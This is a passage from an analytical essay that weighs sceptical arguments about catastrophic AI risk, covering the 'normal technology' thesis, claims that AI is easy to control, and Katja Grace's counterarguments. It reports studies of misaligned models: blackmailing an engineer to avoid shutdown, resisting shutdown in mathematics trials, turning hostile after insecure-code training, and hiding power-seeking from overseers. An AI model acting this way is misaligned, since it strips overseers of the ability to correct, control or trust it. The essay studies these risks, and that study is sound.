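Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a new model should change anyone's view of their thesis much, whether the model disappoints or impresses. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In a footnote to the guide, though, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one.

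Narayanan gave Cotra more specific answers. Cotra asked about a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that Narayanan would want to use it. Narayanan said this "would definitely be a big shift". People had expected such assistants soon after the release of GPT-4, but developers ran into unreliability, high costs, a poor grasp of context and attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI reads. If developers overcame all these barriers within one or two years, even for one application, Narayanan would want to understand how they did it so quickly. An agent that did the job reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell would also be convincing, since Narayanan expects costs to fall.

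Both cases bear on the gap between capability and useful products. Narayanan proposed another test of this gap, in which developers train an AI almost entirely in a laboratory to do a task such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Success would show that AI can learn real-world tasks without years of real-world practice.

Other observations would affect the safety argument. If better AI began to help cyberattackers more than defenders, Narayanan would consider that development might need to be slowed at some level of capability. Cotra also described a trial in which AI could guide random high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would still prefer to screen the materials, but could see the case for some kind of pause if the evidence were compelling and a pause would keep attackers from gaining the ability.

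In another of Cotra's examples, AI companies begin to defer to their AI systems across a broad range of work, letting them lead teams and move large sums of money. Narayanan said that this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change many of the opinions they had discussed. The example matters because figures on ordinary businesses would not capture it.

### Gradual change and ordinary technology

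The critics' best argument accepts that change will be gradual. The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) makes the same point as Shah, that gradual progress can be fast. Even the *AI 2027* scenario contains no discontinuity. The paper compares such progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski down. The project's members repeated the point about continuity in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with their opponents, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues.

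Decades of gradual change would not show that AI is ordinary, because a technology can spread slowly and still do what no earlier technology did. The writer Derek Thompson observed in 2026 that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Cotra asked Narayanan about a future in which human chief executives keep their titles but must let AI make every decision because all their competitors do. Narayanan replied that we are "definitely headed for that world", though gradually, but he was not sure that it was a safety risk. He compared AI to the internet, without which no company could compete today.

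The comparison with the internet is weak where it matters most, because the internet doesn't choose a company's strategy. If people handed over such decisions gradually over 50 years and then found that they couldn't take them back, slow adoption would not have protected them. Cappelen and colleagues would count that as a failure to survive if people could no longer control their own destiny. Slow adoption therefore supports a low estimate of risk for the next few decades much better than for all time.

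The AI Futures Project also argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. In its scenario, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and the military. A hospital that adopts AI cautiously doesn't slow down an AI company that uses its latest model for research. Once that company has a superintelligence, it could use the system to get around other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Self-driving cars needed years of practice, but the critics note that teenagers learn to drive in a few months and conclude that future AI may need less data.

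The critics agree that monitoring and limits on access are useful safety measures while AI is close to human level. They grant that such methods might work indefinitely if AI remained as limited as they think Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But they compare a hostile superintelligence to a foreign intelligence service. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals, but an agency that faces foreign spies must also make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy. Alignment is the equivalent precaution for AI. So the two sides largely agree about what would be safe if AI stayed near human level, but disagree about whether it will.

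Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter, just as further measurements settled whether a particular asteroid would hit the Earth. The critics also dispute this label, answering that it doesn't justify acting as if the risk were zero. Like other undercutting arguments, it weakens confident predictions of doom but doesn't by itself show that the risk is small.

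Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that they never used "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but they wanted a contrast with the view that AI is an exception to everything we know about technology. Their core thesis is that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so people have many chances to influence the outcome. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology for those who share their outlook.

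Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the evidence for fast adoption. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Almost a year after OpenAI added models to ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day.

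Kapoor still held this position in January 2026. According to the notes to a conversation on the podcast Future Knowledge, Kapoor described AI as a powerful but ordinary technology shaped by human institutions and incentives, and urged people to see it less as destiny and more as infrastructure.

The reply answers the charge of complacency, but it also makes the core thesis less reassuring. Someone who expects catastrophe can agree that AI does harm only when people deploy it, since a company that lets a model run its research has deployed that model. The case that the risk is lower therefore depends on the stronger claims that people will keep control and that AI won't far surpass them.

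### The 2026 figures

AI capability has advanced much faster than its use. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours.

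Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that progress in AI methods might be slow, partly because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. METR's result counts against that suggestion, but not against their main argument, which is compatible with any speed of progress in methods. The result also provides little evidence about reliability, because METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. The assistant Cotra described would have to book the right flight more often than that.

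The step from capability to products looks slower. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. This is good evidence that more output at one stage doesn't bring an equal increase at the next, even in software, which faces fewer laws and safety rules than medicine. But we would see the same pattern whether the delay lasted a year or two or several decades.

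The share of businesses that use AI is the most direct test of slow adoption. In December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American firms used AI, four years after the release of ChatGPT. At the same average pace, the rest would take another 12 years to adopt it. But new technologies rarely spread at a constant pace, and a firm counts as a user whether it has redesigned its work or only drafts emails with a chatbot. The figure is consistent with adoption over decades, but it doesn't rule out faster adoption. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use AI, which supports the critics' point that averages hide the quickest adopters.

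The business figures and the coding study don't show whether AI companies are beginning to defer to their own systems, but Google DeepMind has provided some evidence. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. People were still directing most of the work, so this falls short of the deference that would substantially change Narayanan's mind. But a company could reach that level of deference while three-quarters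 of American firms still used no AI.

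## The view that AI is easy to align

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, went further in their November 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They argued that developers have far more influence over a neural network than parents have over a child, and that giving AI human values will be easy too.

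Pope and Belrose put the risk at about 1%, excluding deliberate misuse. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, describes this figure as the risk of human extinction from AI, but also treats it as the chance that a catastrophic AI takeover will ever happen. In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope puts the chance of "pure AI doom" at less than 1%.

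The estimate requires progress to be gradual in Shah's sense. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from two months earlier, Belrose wrote that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps. Without such jumps, developers can use well-tested AIs to help align slightly stronger ones. AI need not arrive late or spread slowly, though, and Belrose has accepted that it could go from matching professionals at nearly all mental work to clearly surpassing them within a year.

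### Four advantages over parents

A neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, and developers can read and change every one of them. The standard training method, gradient descent, calculates how small changes in the weights would affect performance on a chosen measure, adjusts the weights in the direction that helps, and repeats this many times. Parents can't adjust a child's brain this way, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Belrose and Pope conclude that direct access to the weights should work better.

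Nate Soares of MIRI, who had only skimmed the essay, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Pope answered that the argument had nothing to do with understanding, because gradient descent works even if the person using it has no idea how the network functions.

Pope is right about that, and this advantage would remain after almost any change in training. If a system learned mostly by reinforcement learning, which means trying things and getting a reward for success, on tasks that take days or weeks, its weights would be just as accessible. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. Sam Marks, in a comment on Byrnes's post, worried that training rewards what looks good to human evaluators instead of what they want. Access to the weights doesn't solve that problem, since gradient descent improves whatever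 developers measure.

Belrose and Pope's second argument is that a network could not easily keep a murderous plan through training. The plan would occupy circuitry that does nothing to improve the network's answers, so gradient descent would tend to remove the plan and reuse the circuitry to improve them. Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, replies that an AI with almost any goal could perform well if it understood that it had to. Gradient descent would then make it better at scoring well without changing its goal.

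Byrnes added that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain's own learning erasing it. Belrose was not persuaded and asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire. Neither side settled the matter with an experiment.

This argument is weaker for long tasks. In the first phase of training, a language model predicts text one small piece (a "token") at a time and receives a correction for each. An agent that works on a software project for a week may receive one score at the end. If the project took 10,000 steps, that score applies to all of them, including any dishonest shortcut that helped. Gradient descent still adjusts every part of the network, but with much less information about which steps were good. Developers can add scores along the way if they can tell good intermediate steps from bad ones.

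The third argument is that a model that learns from human writing should acquire morality before it becomes dangerous. Belrose and Pope think human values must be fairly simple, because children learn them within a few years and nearly everyone in a society understands them, whereas science is so complex that people have to divide it among specialists. Once the model had acquired morality, it would want to help its developers keep it moral.

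Soares and Samin both replied that an AI can know what people want without caring about it. Pope considered this another misreading, because the claim was that values are easy for a network to build into its decisions, not just easy to know, so an AI would become aligned before it could destroy civilization.

This argument depends more on human data than the other three do. A language model starts out imitating human text, and Byrnes points out that this imitation doesn't come from a desire to imitate. A system that learned mainly by trial and error would imitate people only where imitation had brought it reward. If it spent its early training running simulated factories, it could become very capable before it had learned much about what people value.

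Belrose has an answer that does not rely on text. People's innate reward systems are simple enough for the genome to encode, yet they reliably produce empathy and parental instincts. Belrose infers that similarly simple rewards might align AI of at least human level. Byrnes agrees that the drives behind compassion are probably simple, perhaps the equivalent of hundreds of lines of code, but says that nobody knows what they are. The rewards developers use for chatbots approximate adults' preferences, which are different from these innate drives. The traits that human reward systems reliably produce are also not all desirable, since Belrose's list of them includes the desire for revenge.

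Finally, developers can test a model in thousands of invented situations and restore it to its original state after each one, which psychologists can't do with human volunteers. Developers can also try different ways of retraining the model and keep whichever works best.

Byrnes objected that this assumes a model stops learning when developers release it. If it keeps changing its own weights as it works, the tests describe an earlier version. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, answered that a year spent observing someone's mind would not become worthless the moment that person read the morning paper. Byrnes accepted this but thought it better to compare the model's learning to how people's values change over years. He likened a capable AI to the founder of a company, who has to keep learning for as long as the company exists.

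Belrose would test continued learning too, by letting the system learn in different environments and watching what happens. This should work if developers can simulate years of varied work before release. Even then, Soares doubts that tests can reproduce the first time an AI has a real chance to take power, a problem Shah also concedes. Scientists' first theories often fail in unfamiliar conditions, as Newton's mechanics did at high energies. This objection applies to language models as much as to other AI systems.

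### How much depends on resemblance

Byrnes asked Belrose and Pope to commit in advance to disavowing the essay if the most powerful future AI turned out to be trained in a meaningfully different way from the language models of 2023. Doing so would concede only that they needed a new argument that such AI is easy to control, not that it is hard to control. Byrnes expected future AI to work more like a brain, and worried that people already building other kinds of AI would take the essay as reassurance. For AI trained like the 2023 language models, Byrnes found many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible, but also many pessimistic claims.

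Belrose refused, replying that the arguments hold in "a very wide range of scenarios" as long as developers adjust the network directly. Even developers who could only give an AI written instructions would be better off than someone trying to influence a human, because they could run controlled experiments.

Belrose is right about part of the list. The ability to alter and test a system carries over to almost any AI that runs on its developers' computers. But these abilities help developers correct faults they can recognise. The early learning of human values is supposed to ensure that there are few serious faults to begin with, and that is the part most likely to fail if training changes. Without it, Belrose and Pope would still have reasons to think alignment possible, but much weaker reasons to think the risk as low as 1%. (A sceptic who considers language models a dead end can't easily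 borrow the full argument either.)

Belrose and Pope have given no estimate of the risk from a very different kind of AI, so the removal test has to use someone else's. In another comment on Byrnes's post, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a risk of about 15% from AIs with human-level abilities if developers make no special effort, because companies would run enormous numbers of them at high speed. If the same figure applied to AI unlike today's, and the risk from familiar AI were zero, Belrose and Pope would have to be at least 93% sure that powerful AI will be of the familiar kind to keep their overall estimate at 1%. If their remaining arguments reduced the 15% to 3%, they would need to be only 67% sure. Their estimate therefore depends on how much testing and correction alone would reduce the risk.

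Future systems might also differ from today's in ability. Belrose and Pope extend their argument to superhuman AI by proposing that each controllable generation helps to control the next. Greenblatt accepts this if each generation can make sure that the next is really aligned, but not if developers can only get useful work out of AIs while preventing them from causing a disaster, because those AIs might stop cooperating once the work became too hard for people to check. Marks, who was very optimistic about models not much smarter than the smartest humans, called the extension to superhuman AI probably the biggest point of disagreement and asked for a concrete proposal. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes OpenAI as saying in 2023 that its alignment techniques relied on human supervision and would not scale to superintelligence.

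Byrnes also objects, apart from the question of resemblance, that some people would not use an easy technical solution even if one existed. They might build an AI with a strong desire to win a war or make money, or just to see what happens, and Byrnes considers a takeover likely in that case. Belrose answers that good people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for millennia, so good AIs should be able to do the same with rogue ones. Belrose also excludes misuse from the 1%. But a researcher who skips a precaution to publish first is careless, and isn't misusing AI in the way a terrorist would. An estimate of takeover risk should include such cases, and none of the four arguments makes them less likely.

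### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Today's powerful AI only partly resembles the systems of 2023. Developers still start by training on human text, but then add reinforcement learning on the longer tasks that Shah described. Byrnes had worried about a similar scenario, in which someone decides language models are safe, adds open-ended reinforcement learning to make them more powerful, and forgets to ask whether the reasons for thinking them safe still apply.

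Belrose proposed a definition that makes it easier to test whether training has given a model good values or only a pleasant manner. By this definition, a model has internalised a goal if it keeps pursuing it in new situations, so the answer depends on how the training generalises.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a case in which training had generalised badly. In fictional dilemmas, models from across the industry sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *How Anthropic aligns its models* reports that the behaviour came from the model's initial training, and that the later, chat-based alignment training had not covered situations in which a model uses tools. This counts against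 the third argument, because learning from a vast amount of human writing had not made the models behave well in a role for which nobody had specifically prepared them.

The remedy supports Belrose and Pope much better. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior then fell to about zero on the test, which is quite different because the AI itself faces the dilemma. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test. In a separate comparison, training on example responses reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, and to 3% when the same responses included ethical reasoning. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on this test.

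Developers found a serious fault, tried several corrections and kept the one that worked, as Belrose and Pope said they could. But training directly on cases like the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test might have chosen the wrong method. The successful result also comes from a test that the researchers knew about and were trying to pass.

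In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since one method can generalize well while most do not. But Lindsey's statement matters more for estimating the risk, because it describes what usually happens rather than one success.

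Researchers outside Anthropic have shown that training can also carry over to behavior it was not meant to affect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. This did not happen when the model was trained on the same code in examples where users asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

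This gives optimists some support. If a small amount of bad training can shift a model's behavior on many subjects, the model probably has a fairly general representation of good and bad conduct, as one would expect if values are easy to learn. Good training might shift behavior just as broadly in the other direction. In both studies, the apparent reasons for an action mattered as well as the action. But a developer who wanted only to teach a model about code would not have expected it to become hostile to humanity, and an estimate of 1% requires developers to foresee such effects or catch them in time. Other kinds of surprises still occur. In 2026, Anthropic described cases of leading models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

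All these models were first trained on human text, so the studies can't show whether alignment training would carry over as well in a system that wasn't. Researchers could learn more by training an agent mainly through reinforcement learning on long tasks, with very little human writing, and then giving it the same three million tokens of ethical advice. If its behavior improved as much as Claude's did, Belrose's claim that the arguments don't depend on language models would have much better support.

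## Katja Grace's gaps and the doubt about power-seeking

Belrose and Pope give a reason to expect alignment to succeed, while Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, looks for places where the argument for catastrophe might fail. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists sixteen gaps in that argument and presents none as decisive. Some may have good answers that Grace hadn't read.

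### Three steps and sixteen gaps

The argument concerns superhuman AI, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. It has three steps:

1. Any such system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If it is, the outcome it wants will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control from people, either rapidly or by slowly accumulating power and resources.

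Grace objects to the first step because "goal-directed" covers very different things. A perfect maximiser always does whatever best serves one fixed measure of success, so it has some reason to control anything that affects the result. No physical system can do all the calculations this requires, and real systems range from a thermostat to a machine that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Businesses may want something in between, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI working for Walmart could make plans and forecasts without ever considering using nanotechnology on customers' brains.

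Grace also described a possible future in which most customers want systems that turn an input into an output, as GPT and DALL-E did in 2022, and few want agents. This looks much less likely now that developers train agents on long tasks. But an agent that can complete a week of programming work is not necessarily a maximiser, so the objection to the first step still has some force.

The second step assumes that a small error in an AI's goals would be disastrous. Grace replies that people's values differ too, and an AI's values might differ from yours no more than your neighbour's do. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. If we left boredom out of an AI's values, for example, the best possible future by those values might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compares leaving out a value to drawing a face without a nose. A child working from memory might do that, but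 image generators trained on many faces almost never do. One commenter objected that faces are visible and values are not, so a system that learns from our behaviour may copy our mistakes as well. Grace concedes that the comparison fails if training produces a system that only pretends to share our goals, because its real goals could then be almost anything.

Goals may also be too short-term to be dangerous. A player who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time acquiring resources to improve their chess.

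Nine of the gaps concern the third step. Grace argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A system slightly smarter than one person therefore shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. Grace admits that this argument may not be very reassuring, since AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

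Other gaps in this step concern how far performance can rise above the human level, whether people with good AI tools could keep up with AI agents, and whether people would trust agents enough to employ them. Intelligence also seems to bring less power than the argument assumes. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and elephants do not rule gnats despite being more intelligent.

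The last gap concerns the whole argument. Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" and finds that most of the argument still works. Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from ours, and they can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. One could answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. Grace accepts that this may be the relevant difference. If it is, the argument about AI has to include it as a premise.

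### When the argument fails

Most of these gaps are undercutting defeaters. For example, if intelligence brings less power than people assume, that weakens one argument for catastrophe but does not show that AI is safe. Grace describes what the world might look like if each gap mattered, which partly meets Cappelen and colleagues' demand that sceptics provide survival stories, but these descriptions are not evidence that we live in such a world.

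Suppose a reader of the list gives the first step a 50% chance of being right, the second 50% if the first is right, and the third 50% if both are. The argument is then sound with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. To get from there to the risk of catastrophe, we also need to know how likely catastrophe is if the argument is unsound. Call this r, and suppose that the risk is 90% if the argument is sound:

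P(C) = 0.125 × 0.90 + 0.875 × r

| Risk if the argument is unsound (r) | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 12.1% |
| 5% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 37.5% |

A change in r affects the result seven times as much as an equal change in the 90%, and Grace's gaps provide almost no information about r. Someone worried about AI for other reasons could accept every doubt on the list and still arrive at 37.5%.

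The first row matters to optimists because moderate doubt about all three steps still leaves a risk of 11%, even if nothing else could go wrong. To get the risk down to 1%, the reader would have to think each step no more than about 22% likely. Grace's conclusion is consistent with this. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but finds it hard to see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

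These estimates change moderately when a critic fills a gap. With r at 5%, proving one of the steps would raise the risk from 15.6% to about 26%, and proving two would raise it to 47.5%. A single gap also matters to people who are confident in the argument. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* is a reply by someone who finds all three steps likely and would change their overall estimate if they changed their mind about any one. If such a person gives each step a 90% chance, the argument is 73% likely to be sound, and lowering one step to 50% reduces that to 40.5%.

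Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that earlier work already addresses Grace's points, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. If such a version exists, r should include its probability. A reader who finds a gap in one version and then sets r near zero is assuming that nobody can fix it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

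In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described "six stages of doom" for Donald Trump's campaign and gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* uses this forecast to illustrate the general mistake of dividing an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a very low one. Six stages at 50% each come to about 1.6%.

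*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main complaint, which is that people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived the first three stages is probably stronger than we thought, so we should be more confident about the fourth. The same could be true of Grace's steps. If AI systems turned out to be strongly goal-directed and to have terrible goals, we would have learned that some hopeful assumptions about training were wrong. If that raises the probabilities of the later steps from 50% to 60% and 70%, the argument has a 21% chance of being sound.

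People are also reluctant to give any stage a high probability. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* calculates that this required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Someone who avoids such figures because they sound overconfident can make any event look improbable by adding stages. This mistake is easy to make with Grace's list because it is so long. If each of the sixteen gaps independently had only a 10% chance of breaking the argument, the argument would have an 18.5% chance of surviving. But the gaps aren't independent, since several express nearly the same doubt about how close an AI's values would be to ours.

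A third problem is that some stages may be unnecessary. Grace's third step requires either a rapid takeover or a gradual one, so doubts about rapid self-improvement don't count against the gradual one.

Multiplying probabilities is still valid despite these objections. Carlsmith's six-step argument avoids the first one because, as Thorstad notes, each step is conditional on the steps before it. Carlsmith's answer also did not end up close to zero after six steps. Bales and colleagues report an estimate of over 10% by 2070, which requires an average of at least 68% per step. But *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that the method systematically underestimates the probability of AI takeover, even with conditional probabilities.

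*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that pessimists can make the opposite mistake. Someone who lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a chance of only 5% gets a total of 40%. Silver's 2% is also weaker evidence against staged estimates than it seems, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

### Power and randomly chosen goals

One of Grace's gaps could matter more than the others. Grace would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help with that, but it would take so many resources and be so difficult that it isn't worth considering. If AI systems were in the same position, even those with bad goals would mostly not try to take over. The argument for AI risk therefore needs some reason to think that AI systems would pursue power.

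The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is instrumental convergence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain means, such as survival and resources, help with almost any goal, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that the second claim does not follow from the first, because something useful may still not be worth the time and risk of trying to get it.

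Gallow then tests the second half by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we don't know. Every way the world could turn out gets a number for how well it satisfies Sia. Gallow draws these numbers at random so that we expect the same number for every world, numbers above and below that average are equally likely, and learning one number tells us nothing about the others. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected value. If there are only two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With more options or a series of choices, three biases appear.

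Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. If P(W) is the probability that an option leads to world W, Gallow measures how little the option leaves to chance by

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²)

An option that is certain to lead to one world scores 1, while an option spread evenly over four worlds scores 0.5. The value of the second option is an average of four random numbers and tends to stay near the middle. The certain option is more likely to be very good or very bad, which makes it more likely to be the best one available. (This result also assumes that the random numbers follow a normal distribution.)

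Sia also tends to keep its options open. Suppose it can take one prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. It takes today's prize only if it prefers that prize to all nine others. If each of the ten prizes is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance of that is 10%.

Sia's third bias is towards keeping its present desires. In a simple case, Sia can keep them and choose freely between two outcomes, or change them and be sure to end up with a third. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one it likes best, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this item on Bostrom's list. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

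Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving oneself or staying alive. A bias towards keeping options open can even favour danger. Suppose an agent, Sia, can either make a safe choice that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. She will tend to play roulette. A bias towards an action also doesn't make that action likely. A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

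The result is a good answer to anyone who infers catastrophe from complete ignorance of an AI's goals. It is much less informative about real systems because it assumes that desires are random, as Bales and colleagues note. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that this assumption was the place to object, but asked critics which probabilities they would use instead. Real goals tend to have more structure. A system that wants money will value $3 million about as much as $2.9 million, which breaks the assumption that we can learn nothing about one outcome's value from another's. Resources would also help such a system in many situations.

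Christiano's worry that training for reward could lead AI agents to seek power does not depend on their goals being random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that developers who punish the power-seeking they notice may teach the system to seek power discreetly. This is a better argument than one from ignorance, though it doesn't establish how much power such a system would seek.

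Mathematical theorems have the same limitation. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that if we swap the rewards of different outcomes, most arrangements favour actions that keep more options open. An agent that is switched off has no options, so most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies with Dreamland, a huge imaginary network of states where an AI only counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the same reasoning most AI systems would go there and stay. If that seems absurd, counting options is a poor way to predict what a trained system will do.

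### Conflict and the off switch

An AI could seek power and have goals that conflict with ours without destroying us. Svarc compares AI systems to countries, which plan for the long term, favour some people over others and often come into conflict. We would want an explanation of how such a conflict would end humanity before accepting that it will. A parent needs some power to look after their children, but more power is not always better. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs a much stronger thesis, which Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of getting what it wants overall is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

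Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but they see two problems with comparing AI systems to countries. Countries deter one another because they are comparable in strength, but people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. The comparison is also less comforting over thousands of years, because countries themselves might well cause an extinction-level disaster in that time. They add that power-seeking would be more dangerous if people treated AI systems badly, by constantly replacing them, taking what they produce and frustrating their goals.

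They then concede more than this reply suggests, saying they need instrumental convergence only to lower the probability of alignment by a few percentage points. If it lowered the probability from 50% to 45%, their moderate optimist's estimate of the risk would rise from 6.25% to about 6.9%. Refuting instrumental convergence completely would then make little difference to them, because they have other reasons to doubt that alignment will work. It would matter a great deal to someone who fears catastrophe mainly because of power-seeking.

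If an AI began to do something dangerous, people could try to switch it off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the claim that this would be difficult just when it mattered most. An AI might want to stay on to finish a task, but an existential catastrophe would greatly set back most goals. To conclude that the AI would resist shutdown even if staying on led to such a catastrophe, we must assume that it cares little about human welfare or that its other goals outweigh the disaster.

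Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that the next request would shut them down. Without further instructions, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When they were asked to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instructions said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials. Researchers at DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once they were told either exactly how to comply or why they were being shut down.

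Thorstad concludes that confusion about instructions explains much of the behaviour, and that one low-stakes study can't support a prediction about catastrophes. That seems right. But the models that resisted by default were the most capable of the thirteen, and the problem disappears only when people word their requests carefully, which they may not do in an emergency.

Thorstad answers more generally that a request to shut down gives an AI new information. If people urgently ask it to stop, it should think a disaster more likely, and if it respects their wishes, it has a further reason to comply. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. The argument works only if the AI cares about what people want or about the harm they fear. Thorstad thinks an AI could fall well short of perfect alignment and still care enough, so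 the doubt about power-seeking depends on at least modest success in alignment.

### Routes that need no power-seeking AI

Even if this doubt is correct and no AI ever seeks a dangerous amount of power on its own initiative, someone might deliberately build one that does, as Bales and colleagues point out. Terrorists could also misuse an obedient AI.

The danger extends beyond terrorists. AI Impacts describes an argument that people who agree about what is good in today's world might choose very different futures if AI gave them far more power, and that most other people might consider the result catastrophic. One counterargument is that this applies to anything that gives people more power, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. The original argument may still be enough to keep r above zero.

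Another route is gradual disempowerment, which Critch and Tsimerman include in their review of earlier work. Humanity slowly loses control of the large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. This can happen even if the AI systems don't seek power. It could begin as in Cotra's example, where chief executives must let AI make decisions because their competitors do.

Rosenberg and colleagues collected forecasts that give a rough idea of how much risk would remain if AI never caused extinction intentionally. The median concerned participant's total for the three routes to extinction would fall from 15.5% to 3.5%, and the median sceptic's from 0.06% to 0.04%. The doubt about power-seeking could therefore remove most of a concerned participant's estimate, but it can't be the main reason the sceptics' estimate is so low.

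## How the four main reasons depend on one another

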